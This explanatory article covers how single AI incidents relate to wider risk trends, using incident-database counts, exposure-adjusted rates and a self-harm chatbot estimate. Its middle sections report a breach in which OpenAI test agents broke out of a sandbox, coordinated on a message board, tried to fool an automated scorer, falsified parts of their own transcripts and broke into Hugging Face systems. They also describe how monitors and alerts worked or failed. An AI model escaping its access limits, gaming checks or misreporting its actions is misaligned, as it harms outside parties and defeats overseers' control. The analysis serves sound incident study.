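# Linking single AI incidents to wider trends in risk

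## What it means to link one AI failure to a trend

An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it. Examples include a self-driving car that hits a cyclist, a chatbot that encourages a distressed user to hurt himself, and a fraudster who clones a voice to extract money. When such a failure becomes public, people ask whether it was a one-off or a sign that risk is growing, and many answer by pointing to a rising count. The best-known count comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), an edited public collection drawn mostly from news reports. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the database held 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. It held fewer than 100 a year until 2022.

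The rise in these yearly totals is compatible with AI systems failing more often when people use them, with people using them more, and with a larger share of failures being recorded. A common reading is that AI is becoming more dangerous. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*, which used an earlier total of 346 for 2025, blamed safeguards that had struggled to keep pace with misuse. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) interpreted the 362 incidents as a reflection of the broader presence of AI systems in everyday settings. Daniel Atherton, an editor at AIID, told Booth in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that part of the rise was due to closer media scrutiny.

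Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders, so their figures do not depend on news coverage. They found that 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that reported any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey left out China and would miss most harm to private individuals, such as deepfake scams.

### The two main collections

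The AI Incident Database (AIID) launched in 2020. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes it as the work of many people and organisations under the name Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone may submit a report, and people are encouraged to submit doubtful cases too. Human editors then decide whether the report describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one, or falls outside the collection.

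*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' rules for entries. An entry needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, adequate evidence, and harm or a credible near harm. It must also pass a "but-for" test, meaning that the harm would probably not have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. Several articles about one event make one entry, and a later lawsuit over the event does not add another. Editors normally exclude benchmark failures, laboratory demonstrations and routine outages. The harm need not be severe, and a corrected court filing can qualify.

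The second collection is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Software gathers news articles in many languages, groups them into events and labels them, so AIM covers a much wider range of events. Stanford HAI reports that AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. AIM also lists hazards, which are events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. In September 2026 these included a call by the UN's human rights chief for AI regulation. In the same week, AIM gave the label "incident" to Iowa's plan for distributing money from a settlement with Meta over earlier harm to children. Under AIID's rules, a settlement is normally a later stage of the original event and does not add to the count.

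Neither series is fixed. Stanford HAI warns that AIID's totals change for past years as well as the current one, which is probably why 346 became 362 within a few months. In September 2026, the newest entries on the *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page included one about a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest the press had reported in October 2022. AIID dates entries by the event where it can, so a late addition like this raises the total for an earlier year. AIID also describes its admission criteria as adaptive, with a rule set that grows over time, so a rule change can alter the count even when nothing outside the database has changed.

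### One count, three quantities

Some definitions make the competing explanations easier to compare. The *recorded count* is the number of incidents in a database or list, as opposed to the number that happened. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred, such as miles driven, conversations held or sessions run by an AI agent. The *rate* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. *Reporting probability* is the chance that an incident which happened is noticed, disclosed and recorded. On average, apart from the play of chance, the following identity holds:

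recorded count = exposure × rate × reporting probability

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) also explains in words that raw counts from any source mix the tendency to report, the scale of deployment and the frequency of harm per use. Because these three quantities multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the count. The figures below are invented and concern one kind of failure in one kind of AI agent.

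| | Sessions | Failures per 10,000 sessions | Failures that happen | Share recorded | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 2 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Year 2, more use | 2 million | 2 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Year 2, worse systems | 1 million | 4 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Year 2, more reporting | 1 million | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Year 2, much more use of better systems | 4 million | 1 | 400 | 5% | 20 |

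Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell the four versions of Year 2 apart. If only reporting increases, nobody suffers any additional harm. If people use better systems much more, twice as many failures happen even though each session is half as risky. The rise in AIID's total from 233 to 362 is ambiguous in the same way, because it implies that the product of three ratios is about 1.55 but does not reveal any one of them.

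Safety statistics in other fields often account for exposure by dividing harm by the amount of use. The AI Incident Database gives the example of aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A count of deaths alone would have mixed the improvement in safety with the growth in flying. Most kinds of AI harm have no comparable denominator. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the number of articles may grow faster or slower than the use of AI.

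The identity also counts every incident equally, so it cannot show whether incidents are becoming more severe. A death and a corrected court filing each add one to the total. Grading incidents by severity would help, but the grades are unreliable. In a pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the severity of harm in ten AIID incidents, and their agreement scored only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

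A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. AIID's "near harm" is narrower. Atherton and McGregor count an event in which a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one in which the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Better built-in safeguards can therefore keep events out of AIID even if the malfunction is as common as before.

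### Four claims that people run together

An incident is systemic, in the everyday sense used here, when it belongs to a wider pattern. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, as a legal term for risks that come with the most capable general-purpose AI models. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act obliges providers of those models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. A fault that recurs in a simple hiring tool can be systemic in the everyday sense even if no such model is involved.

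In everyday use, "this is part of a trend" can mean several things. In July 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, produced antisemitic language and praised Adolf Hitler. According to Stanford HAI, this happened shortly after a system update relaxed the chatbot's safety filters. xAI removed the content and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies.

The most modest claim is that this kind of failure is possible. One well-documented incident is enough to show this, as the Grok case did for a widely used chatbot producing hate speech in public. A laboratory test may also be enough. McGregor, Paeth and Lam give the example of researchers who fooled image-recognition software with slightly altered street signs, which AIID files as an "issue" because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. An AIID entry is not by itself proof that a failure occurred as described,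 however, because the database records public allegations and does not rule on each factual claim.

The claim that the failure is becoming more frequent is about the number of failures that happen, which is exposure times rate. Supporting it requires counts of the same kind of event from at least two periods, some assurance that the reporting probability held steady or a correction for its change, and enough events that chance is an unlikely explanation. The Grok episode is one event in one month, so it shows that the rate is above zero but gives almost no information about whether the rate is rising or falling.

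Whether failures are becoming more frequent *per use* is a separate question, and answering it requires a measure of exposure. The two questions can have opposite answers, as Mengesha and colleagues found when they examined how chatbots respond to American users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and scaled this up to all chatbots in the United States. From OpenAI's own gradings of its models, they then inferred that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

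On these assumptions, the relevant conversations grew from about 4 million in 2024 to about 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it grew from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of these failures rose about 1.7-fold, but their share of relevant conversations fell from 60% to 33%. A campaigner who says that chatbots are doing more of this harm and a developer who says that they are getting safer could both be right. The estimate is rough because it extends one company's figures about its own product to every other chatbot. When the researchers allowed for the uncertainty, they put only a 59% weight on the conclusion that use had grown while harm per use fell, with 32% on no clear verdict and 10% on a rise in both.

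The same study shows that a recorded count can diverge from the underlying harm. Its search of AIID found two cases of individual people for 2024 and six for 2025, a threefold rise, while the estimated harm rose 1.7-fold. If both series counted the same thing, the identity would attribute the remaining factor of about 1.8 to a higher probability of reporting. But they don't count quite the same thing, because AIID's cases are suicides and other crises of particular people, while the estimate counts conversations. With only two cases in the first year, chance alone could also account for much of the gap.

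The hardest claim to support is that a particular incident happened *because of* the trend. A rising rate does not establish the cause of any one event. In the invented example, when worse systems double the failures from 200 to 400, about half of the second year's failures would have been expected at the old rate, and the count does not show which half. Supporting the claim requires comparing the probability of the incident with what it would have been without the trend. Grok's outburst had a specific, immediate cause in the relaxed filters. Someone who wanted to blame rising capability or wider use would have to show that, without them, the same update would have been less likely to cause the outburst.

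### Capability and deployment

"The trend" can mean a trend in capability or a trend in deployment. A trend in capability is a change in what systems can do at their best, even if someone has to draw that performance out. A trend in deployment is a change in how many people use the systems, for which tasks and with what permissions. More deployment raises exposure, while more capability mainly affects the rate, which it may raise or lower. Booth contrasts a self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist, where the harm comes from a limitation of the system, with deepfakes, where harm has grown as the technology improved. Better perception should make such collisions rarer, but deepfake fraud gets easier as video generation improves.

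The two trends are also hard to separate, because people use a system more, and trust it with more consequential work, once it becomes good enough. But they call for different responses. If growing exposure is driving the harm, Mengesha and colleagues suggest that limits on deployment or access may work best. If harm per use is driving it, attention should go to how the system fails.

A yearly total hides differences between types of incident. Within AIID, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, according to an automated classification that Booth cites, while reports of malicious actors using AI had grown eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. A new self-driving car collision therefore adds one to the total but is poor evidence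 of why the total is rising.

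## Establish what failed and what kind of event it was

Before looking for a trend, an investigator has to know what happened in the incident that prompted the question. Press accounts of a single failure may describe a dangerous model, a careless company or a badly built test, and each description suggests different earlier events to compare it with.

The investigator first builds a timeline from logs and dated documents, then lists the contributing causes: the model's behaviour and permissions, how people had set up the system, what they told it to do, and gaps in monitoring. For each cause, the investigator asks whether the event would have happened without it. The best way to answer is to rerun the case with only that factor changed, for example with an older model or a corrected set-up.

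METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed a similar list for outside investigators in July 2026, after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active, and whether the models deceived people or colluded. A separate inquiry would look for the root cause, for example by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower ones could supply the basic facts sooner.

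### The Hugging Face breach in sequence

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems, and attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, which are programs that let a model take long series of actions with software tools. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI said that the agents were its own and had been taking an internal test.

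The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The company switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The timeline below comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

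| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In training, an agent whose task depends on files it cannot reach tries to get internet access through an internal store of software packages, and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents with a similarly blocked task leave notes in the store, which turns into an improvised message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and an internal team notices some of the activity |
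| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agent activity crashes the store. OpenAI finds the compromise, rebuilds the store, blocks the known route and resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route and start a new message board |
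| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 19–20 July | An alert about a further attack, on OpenAI's own infrastructure, leads staff to connect OpenAI's agents with the breach |

Records show that agents tried to get around limits on their access for nine weeks before the breach, so a timeline starting on 11 July would make the breach look sudden. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI said more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

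### What each investigation could see

OpenAI had the logs, the infrastructure and the models' training records, and says it reviewed millions of model runs, but it was investigating itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the outside account, a joint report by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and questioned nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

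OpenAI did not pay for this work, but it supplied free computing credits and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. After the incident, OpenAI locked away the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and the investigators could not query it. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

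The agreed scope matters more for questions about trends. It ran from 26 June to 13 July and left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so OpenAI's account of the May episodes and its training runs relies solely on the company's word.

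The investigators had so much material that they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to do most of the reading. They caught several errors in the agents' work and expect that they missed others. At least 7% of the transcripts were also defective because the agents in them had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial.

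### What the agents were trying to do

The first explanation was that the agents were trying to get the test answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass, and that they might not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's August report gives the same aim but calls the behaviour cheating.

Wijk and colleagues instead emphasize the agents' concern with how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But their chains of thought show that they expected an automated scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag and to reject any obtained the wrong way. They tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about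 700 of them joined the attack.

The two accounts overlap. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other test runs. When each agent was assigned one main motive, it was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

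The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their flags, an idea they took from the published paper on ExploitGym. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the generated flags would have earned full marks. The agents' mistake helped cause the breach, and an investigator who examined only the network and its permissions would have missed it.

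The transcripts also weaken Fortune's suggestion that the agents may not have seen their work as cheating. Agents often wrote that they were acting outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts, but these doubts very rarely changed what they did. In one case, an agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part.

These findings affect which other events resemble this one. If the agents were mainly trying to get answers, the breach belongs with a long record of AI systems finding shortcuts to a high score. If they were mainly trying to fool the scorer, it also belongs with cases of AI systems interfering with the checks on their work. Even then, classing it as deception of people would be a mistake, because wherever the investigators saw agents planning to tamper with transcripts, the aim was to trick the automated scorer.

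### Would the breach have happened without each cause?

| Contributing cause | Main evidence | Would the breach have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | OpenAI found that cheating increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident | Probably not, since the agents had to try to get out before any weakness in the network mattered |
| Tasks with no valid solution | 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that no model had ever solved | Less likely, though agents had also broken out in May during other work |
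| A way out of the sandbox | Agents used flaws in the package store that nobody had known about | No, but closing one route did not prevent it |
| Human instruction | OpenAI told agents to use only the specified weakness and said that other approaches would fail | Yes, as far as the record shows, because nobody asked for the breach |
| Weak monitoring and response | Staff let the June run continue after an alert | Perhaps not, if staff had stopped the tests and kept them stopped |

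Several causes can pass this test at once, because the breach needed all of them. The table therefore cannot be used to divide blame among them. Estimating how much a factor raised the probability of an event requires a separate calculation, the attributable fraction, which compares the event's probability with and without the factor.

The evidence on unsolvable tasks is strong, but it doesn't fully separate impossibility from difficulty. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If 93% of the tasks under discussion came from that group, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. But an unsolved task need not be impossible. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join in as tasks got harder and as they spent longer reasoning, so difficulty may account for part of the effect. Wijk and colleagues cite a higher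 estimate from ExploitGym's developers, who think that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the intended weakness. If so, models must have obtained the flags for some "solved" tasks in an unintended way.

In early July, OpenAI blocked the route that agents had used to gain administrator access and replaced the store, which erased the old message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to the internet and another way to leave messages. The repairs accidentally showed that the breach did not depend on the flaw OpenAI had fixed, although it did require some way out of the network. The comparison with the earlier tests is imperfect because, according to OpenAI, the research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access existed. It may have learned then what to look for.

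Monitoring is harder to judge, because an alert prevents a breach only if someone acts on it. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to read chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But in June staff received an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and let the run continue. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

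All these answers depend on whether the investigator counts breaches or attempts. Without a way out of the sandbox there would have been no breach of Hugging Face, but there would probably still have been attempts, like the one that failed on 8 May. An investigator who counts breaches will therefore find that the network was decisive, but will learn less about the model than by counting attempts.

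### Running the case again

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, replacing the light instructions OpenAI gives research models with a commercial product's instructions and supporting software could cut this behaviour to less than 1% of its earlier level. This suggests that the set-up made a large difference.

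The result has several limits as evidence about cause. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not separate their effects. In its report, OpenAI calls the product ChatGPT in one passage and Codex, its coding tool, in another, and it does not say which model it tested. A relative figure is also a poor guide to how many agents would still break out. A hundredfold drop from 700 attackers would still leave seven, and in July a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

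OpenAI also replayed records from the incident through its "auto-review" system, in which a second model examines risky actions before an agent takes them. The system flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. But the agents had no chance to look for a way around a refusal during the replay. These agents found a new route within about a day of resuming work in July, so the replay may overstate how well the safeguard would have worked.

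Two other comparisons would help. Giving the same model the same light instructions but only solvable tasks would show how much the broken tasks contributed. Giving an older model the original tasks and network would help show whether the breach depended on recent gains in capability. If the older model tried to get out and failed, the newer model's skill made the difference. If it never tried, the change was in propensity, or how readily a system does something in ordinary conditions. OpenAI's report describes neither experiment.

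### Which trend the breach can speak to

If an incident happened because people misconfigured a test, and the behaviour stops once they correct the configuration, the incident is evidence about how carefully companies run their systems. It could support a claim that testing practice is failing to keep up, but not a claim that models are becoming harder to control. If the behaviour continues after the correction, the incident is evidence about the model.

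The Hugging Face breach fits both descriptions in part. OpenAI made operational errors when it gave agents a shared store with shared credentials, used tasks that may have had no solution, and resumed testing two days after finding a serious compromise. The hundredfold drop also suggests an operational failure, although a model that stays within its limits mainly because its instructions encourage it to may still have an underlying tendency to exceed them.

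The training records suggest that the failure lay in the model. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward for it, which made similar conduct more likely. OpenAI does not describe this task as impossible, so the behaviour may not require an impossible task. In its review, OpenAI also found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computer systems became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

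That increase took place within the training of one model. It shows how rewards can strengthen a habit, but not that each new generation of models is worse than the last. The model accounted for 95% of the agents involved, but this does not show that it was more prone to the behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. This evidence supports the limited claim that training of this kind can produce a tendency to break out, and that OpenAI's test conditions allowed that tendency to do harm.

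### Choosing what to count it with

To find out whether such events are becoming more common, the investigator has to choose a reference class, the set of events to count the incident with. The most obvious classes are often too wide. NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from AI misuse or malfunction. The Hugging Face breach falls into the second group, along with voice-cloning fraud and a chatbot's bad medical advice. An investigator who counted that whole group would learn almost nothing about agents that break out of tests, though the division may help an organisation decide who should respond.

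Grouping incidents into too wide a category can hide a trend. Suppose a database records 300 AI incidents in each of two years, and the number in which agents get past limits on their access rises from two to ten. The total stays the same even though these incidents have increased fivefold. The total can also rise because of growth in deepfake fraud, which could be mistaken for growth in agent failures.

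Defining the class of incident too narrowly can create a false trend. An investigator could define it as "groups of AI agents that coordinate on a message board to break into another company". OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of an automated group of agents acting offensively without authorisation, so the count would go from zero to one. But the investigator chose those details because they were striking in this case, so earlier events will not match. Naming a model in the definition has a similar effect, since no incident could have involved GPT-5.6 Sol before it existed.

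Narrow classes can also hide a trend by splitting related events. If one investigator counts only breaches of outside companies and another counts only attacks on a developer's own systems, each may have too few cases to notice that both are becoming more common.

A better definition describes the failure and leaves out incidental details. Here, it could be that an AI agent gets past a limit its operator had placed on its access, without any person asking it to. This covers training, testing and everyday use, and includes events that harmed nobody outside the company. At least four episodes in OpenAI's timeline qualify: 26 May, 26 June, the run of events from 8 to 13 July, and 19 July. The attempt of 8 May does not qualify because it failed, and would need a separate count of attempts.

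AIID alone could not supply this count, because its rules on laboratory demonstrations and near harm might have excluded the May episode. OpenAI identified many of the earlier signs by going back through its records after the July breach. If nobody searches the 2025 records as thoroughly, 2026 will look worse even if agents behaved the same way in both years. The investigator should therefore write down the definition before searching, search every period with equal effort, and report whether a somewhat wider or narrower definition changes the result.

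### Repeated events and uncertain causes

Even with a good definition, someone has to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. The July breach was one intrusion, but it involved about 700 agents, and Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from it. If each agent counted as a separate incident, this breach alone would exceed AIID's total for all of 2025.

AIID classes some of these repetitions as "variants", meaning incidents that have the same causes as a known incident, lead to similar harm and involve the same AI system. McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced the idea because one system can produce many nearly identical incidents. Storing them as variants prevents a single faulty product from dominating the count, while keeping a record of how often the fault recurs.

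Deciding how to count the four OpenAI episodes takes judgement. They share some causes, but only the July breach reached deep into another company's systems, and some of the agents in the 19 July attack ran on a different internal model. An editor could defensibly record one incident with three variants or four separate incidents, but an investigator who switches methods from one year to the next can create a false fourfold rise or hide a real one.

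AIID's editors reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable, even with careful editing, about the cause of an incident, the extent and severity of the harm, and the technical details of the system. They recommend ways of recording incidents that allow for this uncertainty.

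The Hugging Face case was far better documented than most, but its investigators still could not explain everything. For example, a large share of the agents stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why or whether the agents would otherwise have reached their goal. For a typical incident, the public record may not even include the model version or the root cause. An investigator classifying such a case can record every plausible cause, then check whether the trend holds after moving the doubtful cases between classes.

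## Fix what is counted and measure the use behind it

Even after an investigator has decided which events belong together, the total depends on the unit of counting. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident or 700, and the choice of unit also matters when the difference is smaller.

A review by Anthropic found breaches that can be counted as one, three or six, depending on the unit. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which one of its Claude models reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. According to figures that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted from the review, the three incidents involved six runs, four of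 which hit the same organisation. The OECD covers all three incidents in one AIM entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September.

AIM may also have counted these breaches more than once. According to Mengesha and colleagues, AIM's software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of the same event can start a new entry. Anthropic made its disclosure a month before the September entry.

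In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) decided what would count as one record before counting. They collected 602 candidate reports about AI agents and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. A campaign counts as one record however many people it reached. Somebody suffered a real consequence in only 184 of these records, and most of the others describe weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated. They also warn against inferring failure rates from the registry, because it doesn't include the number of agents in use.

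### Entries that stand for thousands of harms

Database entries are an awkward unit because some describe one person and others describe a pattern. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they searched AIID for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one suicide, and 12 for 2025. They used a language model to read the entries, and its estimate for those 12 was between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

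Six of the 12 described individual people, and three described safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give bad replies. The other three were composites, entries that summarise many cases: a warning from the American Psychological Association, an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. The OpenAI statement and the persona assessment account for almost all of the jump.

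| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Cases of individual people in those entries | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Harms the AIID entries stand for, as estimated by a language model | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000- to 55,000-fold |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | nearly 10-fold |
| Individual cases in AIM, without composites and duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
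| Failed conversations, as Mengesha and colleagues estimated them | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a hard lower limit on harm, but this holds only for individual cases, where the true number cannot be smaller than what somebody has recorded. For composites, a model inferred the figure of 10,014 from a summary, and nobody recorded that many events. The model agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other on which entries matched the question, but the researchers reported no such comparison for the harm counts. In a search for deepfake investment scams, the range was absurdly wide, with 21 entries for 2025 representing anywhere from 23 to 970,166 harms.

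An investigator can avoid most of this by listing composites separately and counting only entries about specific events. The count will be small, which is also a problem, but each unit will mean the same thing in both years.

### A question with four parts

To prevent such confusion, Mengesha and colleagues define the question before counting anything. Their template, SORT, has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes the subject to the harm), the risk event (what is counted) and the timeframe. In the self-harm case, the subjects are conversations between American users and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

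This requires the count and the measure of use to share the same unit, here conversations. It also shows when a question is too narrow. For example, a search for only teenagers who died would return few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or people who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high proportion of partial matches as a reason to widen the question.

The analyst next estimates total harm and total exposure, separately, for two periods. Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers:

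- Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
- Tier 2 combines several partial sources into one estimate.
- Tier 3 relies on experts to give a plausible range.
- Tier 4 is to abstain, which they recommend if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. Good crash data with poor mileage data would give a poor rate.

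Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per use, and the trends in exposure and harm per use place the case in one of four trajectories. If both are rising, the case is "escalating". If exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, it is "mitigating". If exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, it is "concentrating", and if both are falling, it is "receding". If the analyst cannot tell the direction of one of the trends, the case is "unclassifiable". The labels describe only direction, so a mitigating case can involve a large and growing amount of harm.

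### The self-harm case, step by step

No public source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues used Tier 2. They started with the number of people who use ChatGPT each week and assumed that 18% of them were in the United States. To scale up to all chatbots, they used ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to about 60% over the two years. They then used OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to estimate how many of these users had relevant conversations. The table gives the two ends of the calculation. The weekly figures in its third and fifth rows are calculated from the others.

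| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users, worldwide | 140 million | about 850 million |
| Weekly US users of all chatbots | about 34 million | about 243 million |
| Relevant conversations per week (0.15% of users) | about 51,000 | about 365,000 |
| Share of replies that are undesired | 60% | 8% |
| Failed conversations per week | about 31,000 | about 29,000 |

They estimated the months in between by linear interpolation, applied the share of undesired replies to each month and added up the results. This produced the yearly totals given earlier, in which relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million and failures from 2.4 million to 4 million. They classed the case as mitigating, with medium confidence.

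By the estimates in the last row of the table, chatbots failed about as many people per week in December 2025 as in January 2024, though the yearly totals hide this. If user numbers grew steadily in between, weekly failures climbed to roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and then dropped when OpenAI replaced its model. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period. A regulator who read in January 2026 that total harm was rising would have been reacting to a trend that, by the same estimates, had reversed the previous August.

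### How sure the classification is

Each of the four estimates (harm and exposure in each of two years) could be far from the true value, so Mengesha and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. They gave each estimate an uncertainty factor *u*, chosen by judgement, so that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate times *u*. They set *u* at 2 for harm, which gives the estimate of 2.4 million a 95% range of 1.2 to 4.8 million, and at 1.5 for exposure.

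Each run draws a value for harm (H) and exposure (E) in both years and computes two trends:

exposure trend = ln(E₂/E₁)

harm-per-use trend = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

A run counts as unclassifiable if its trend is flat, meaning within 0.05 of zero. The published weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

With the stated inputs, harm per use falls in about 82% of runs, rises in about 14% and stays flat in the rest, while exposure rises in practically all of them. The 58.6% is lower than 82% because Mengesha and colleagues apply a penalty when runs disagree about direction, so it should not be read as the probability that chatbots became safer per use. They subtract the share of runs in which harm per use rises from the share in which it falls, which leaves about 68%. They then divide that 68% between mitigating and escalating in proportion to the runs,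 and label the remaining 31.6% unclassifiable. The penalty is defensible as caution, but it accounts for most of the 31.6%, and runs in which harm per use stayed flat account for very little.

### What the fall per use rests on

Mengesha and colleagues computed harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies, so dividing harm by exposure returns that share, averaged over the year. The simulation nevertheless draws harm and exposure independently. The American proportion and the 0.15% cancel out because Mengesha and colleagues held both constant. An error in the overall level of user numbers also cancels out, but their growth during 2025 affects the result. The 33% for 2025 is the average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations while each applied. Had user numbers stayed constant, it would have been about 40%. User growth changes the size of the fall, but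 the fall itself comes from OpenAI's gradings of its own models, extended to every other chatbot.

The gradings come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the August version of GPT-5 gave the desired response 77% of the time and the October version 91%, close to the 80% and 92% in the estimate. But OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so the true numbers of failures could be far below the estimated 2.4 million and 4 million.

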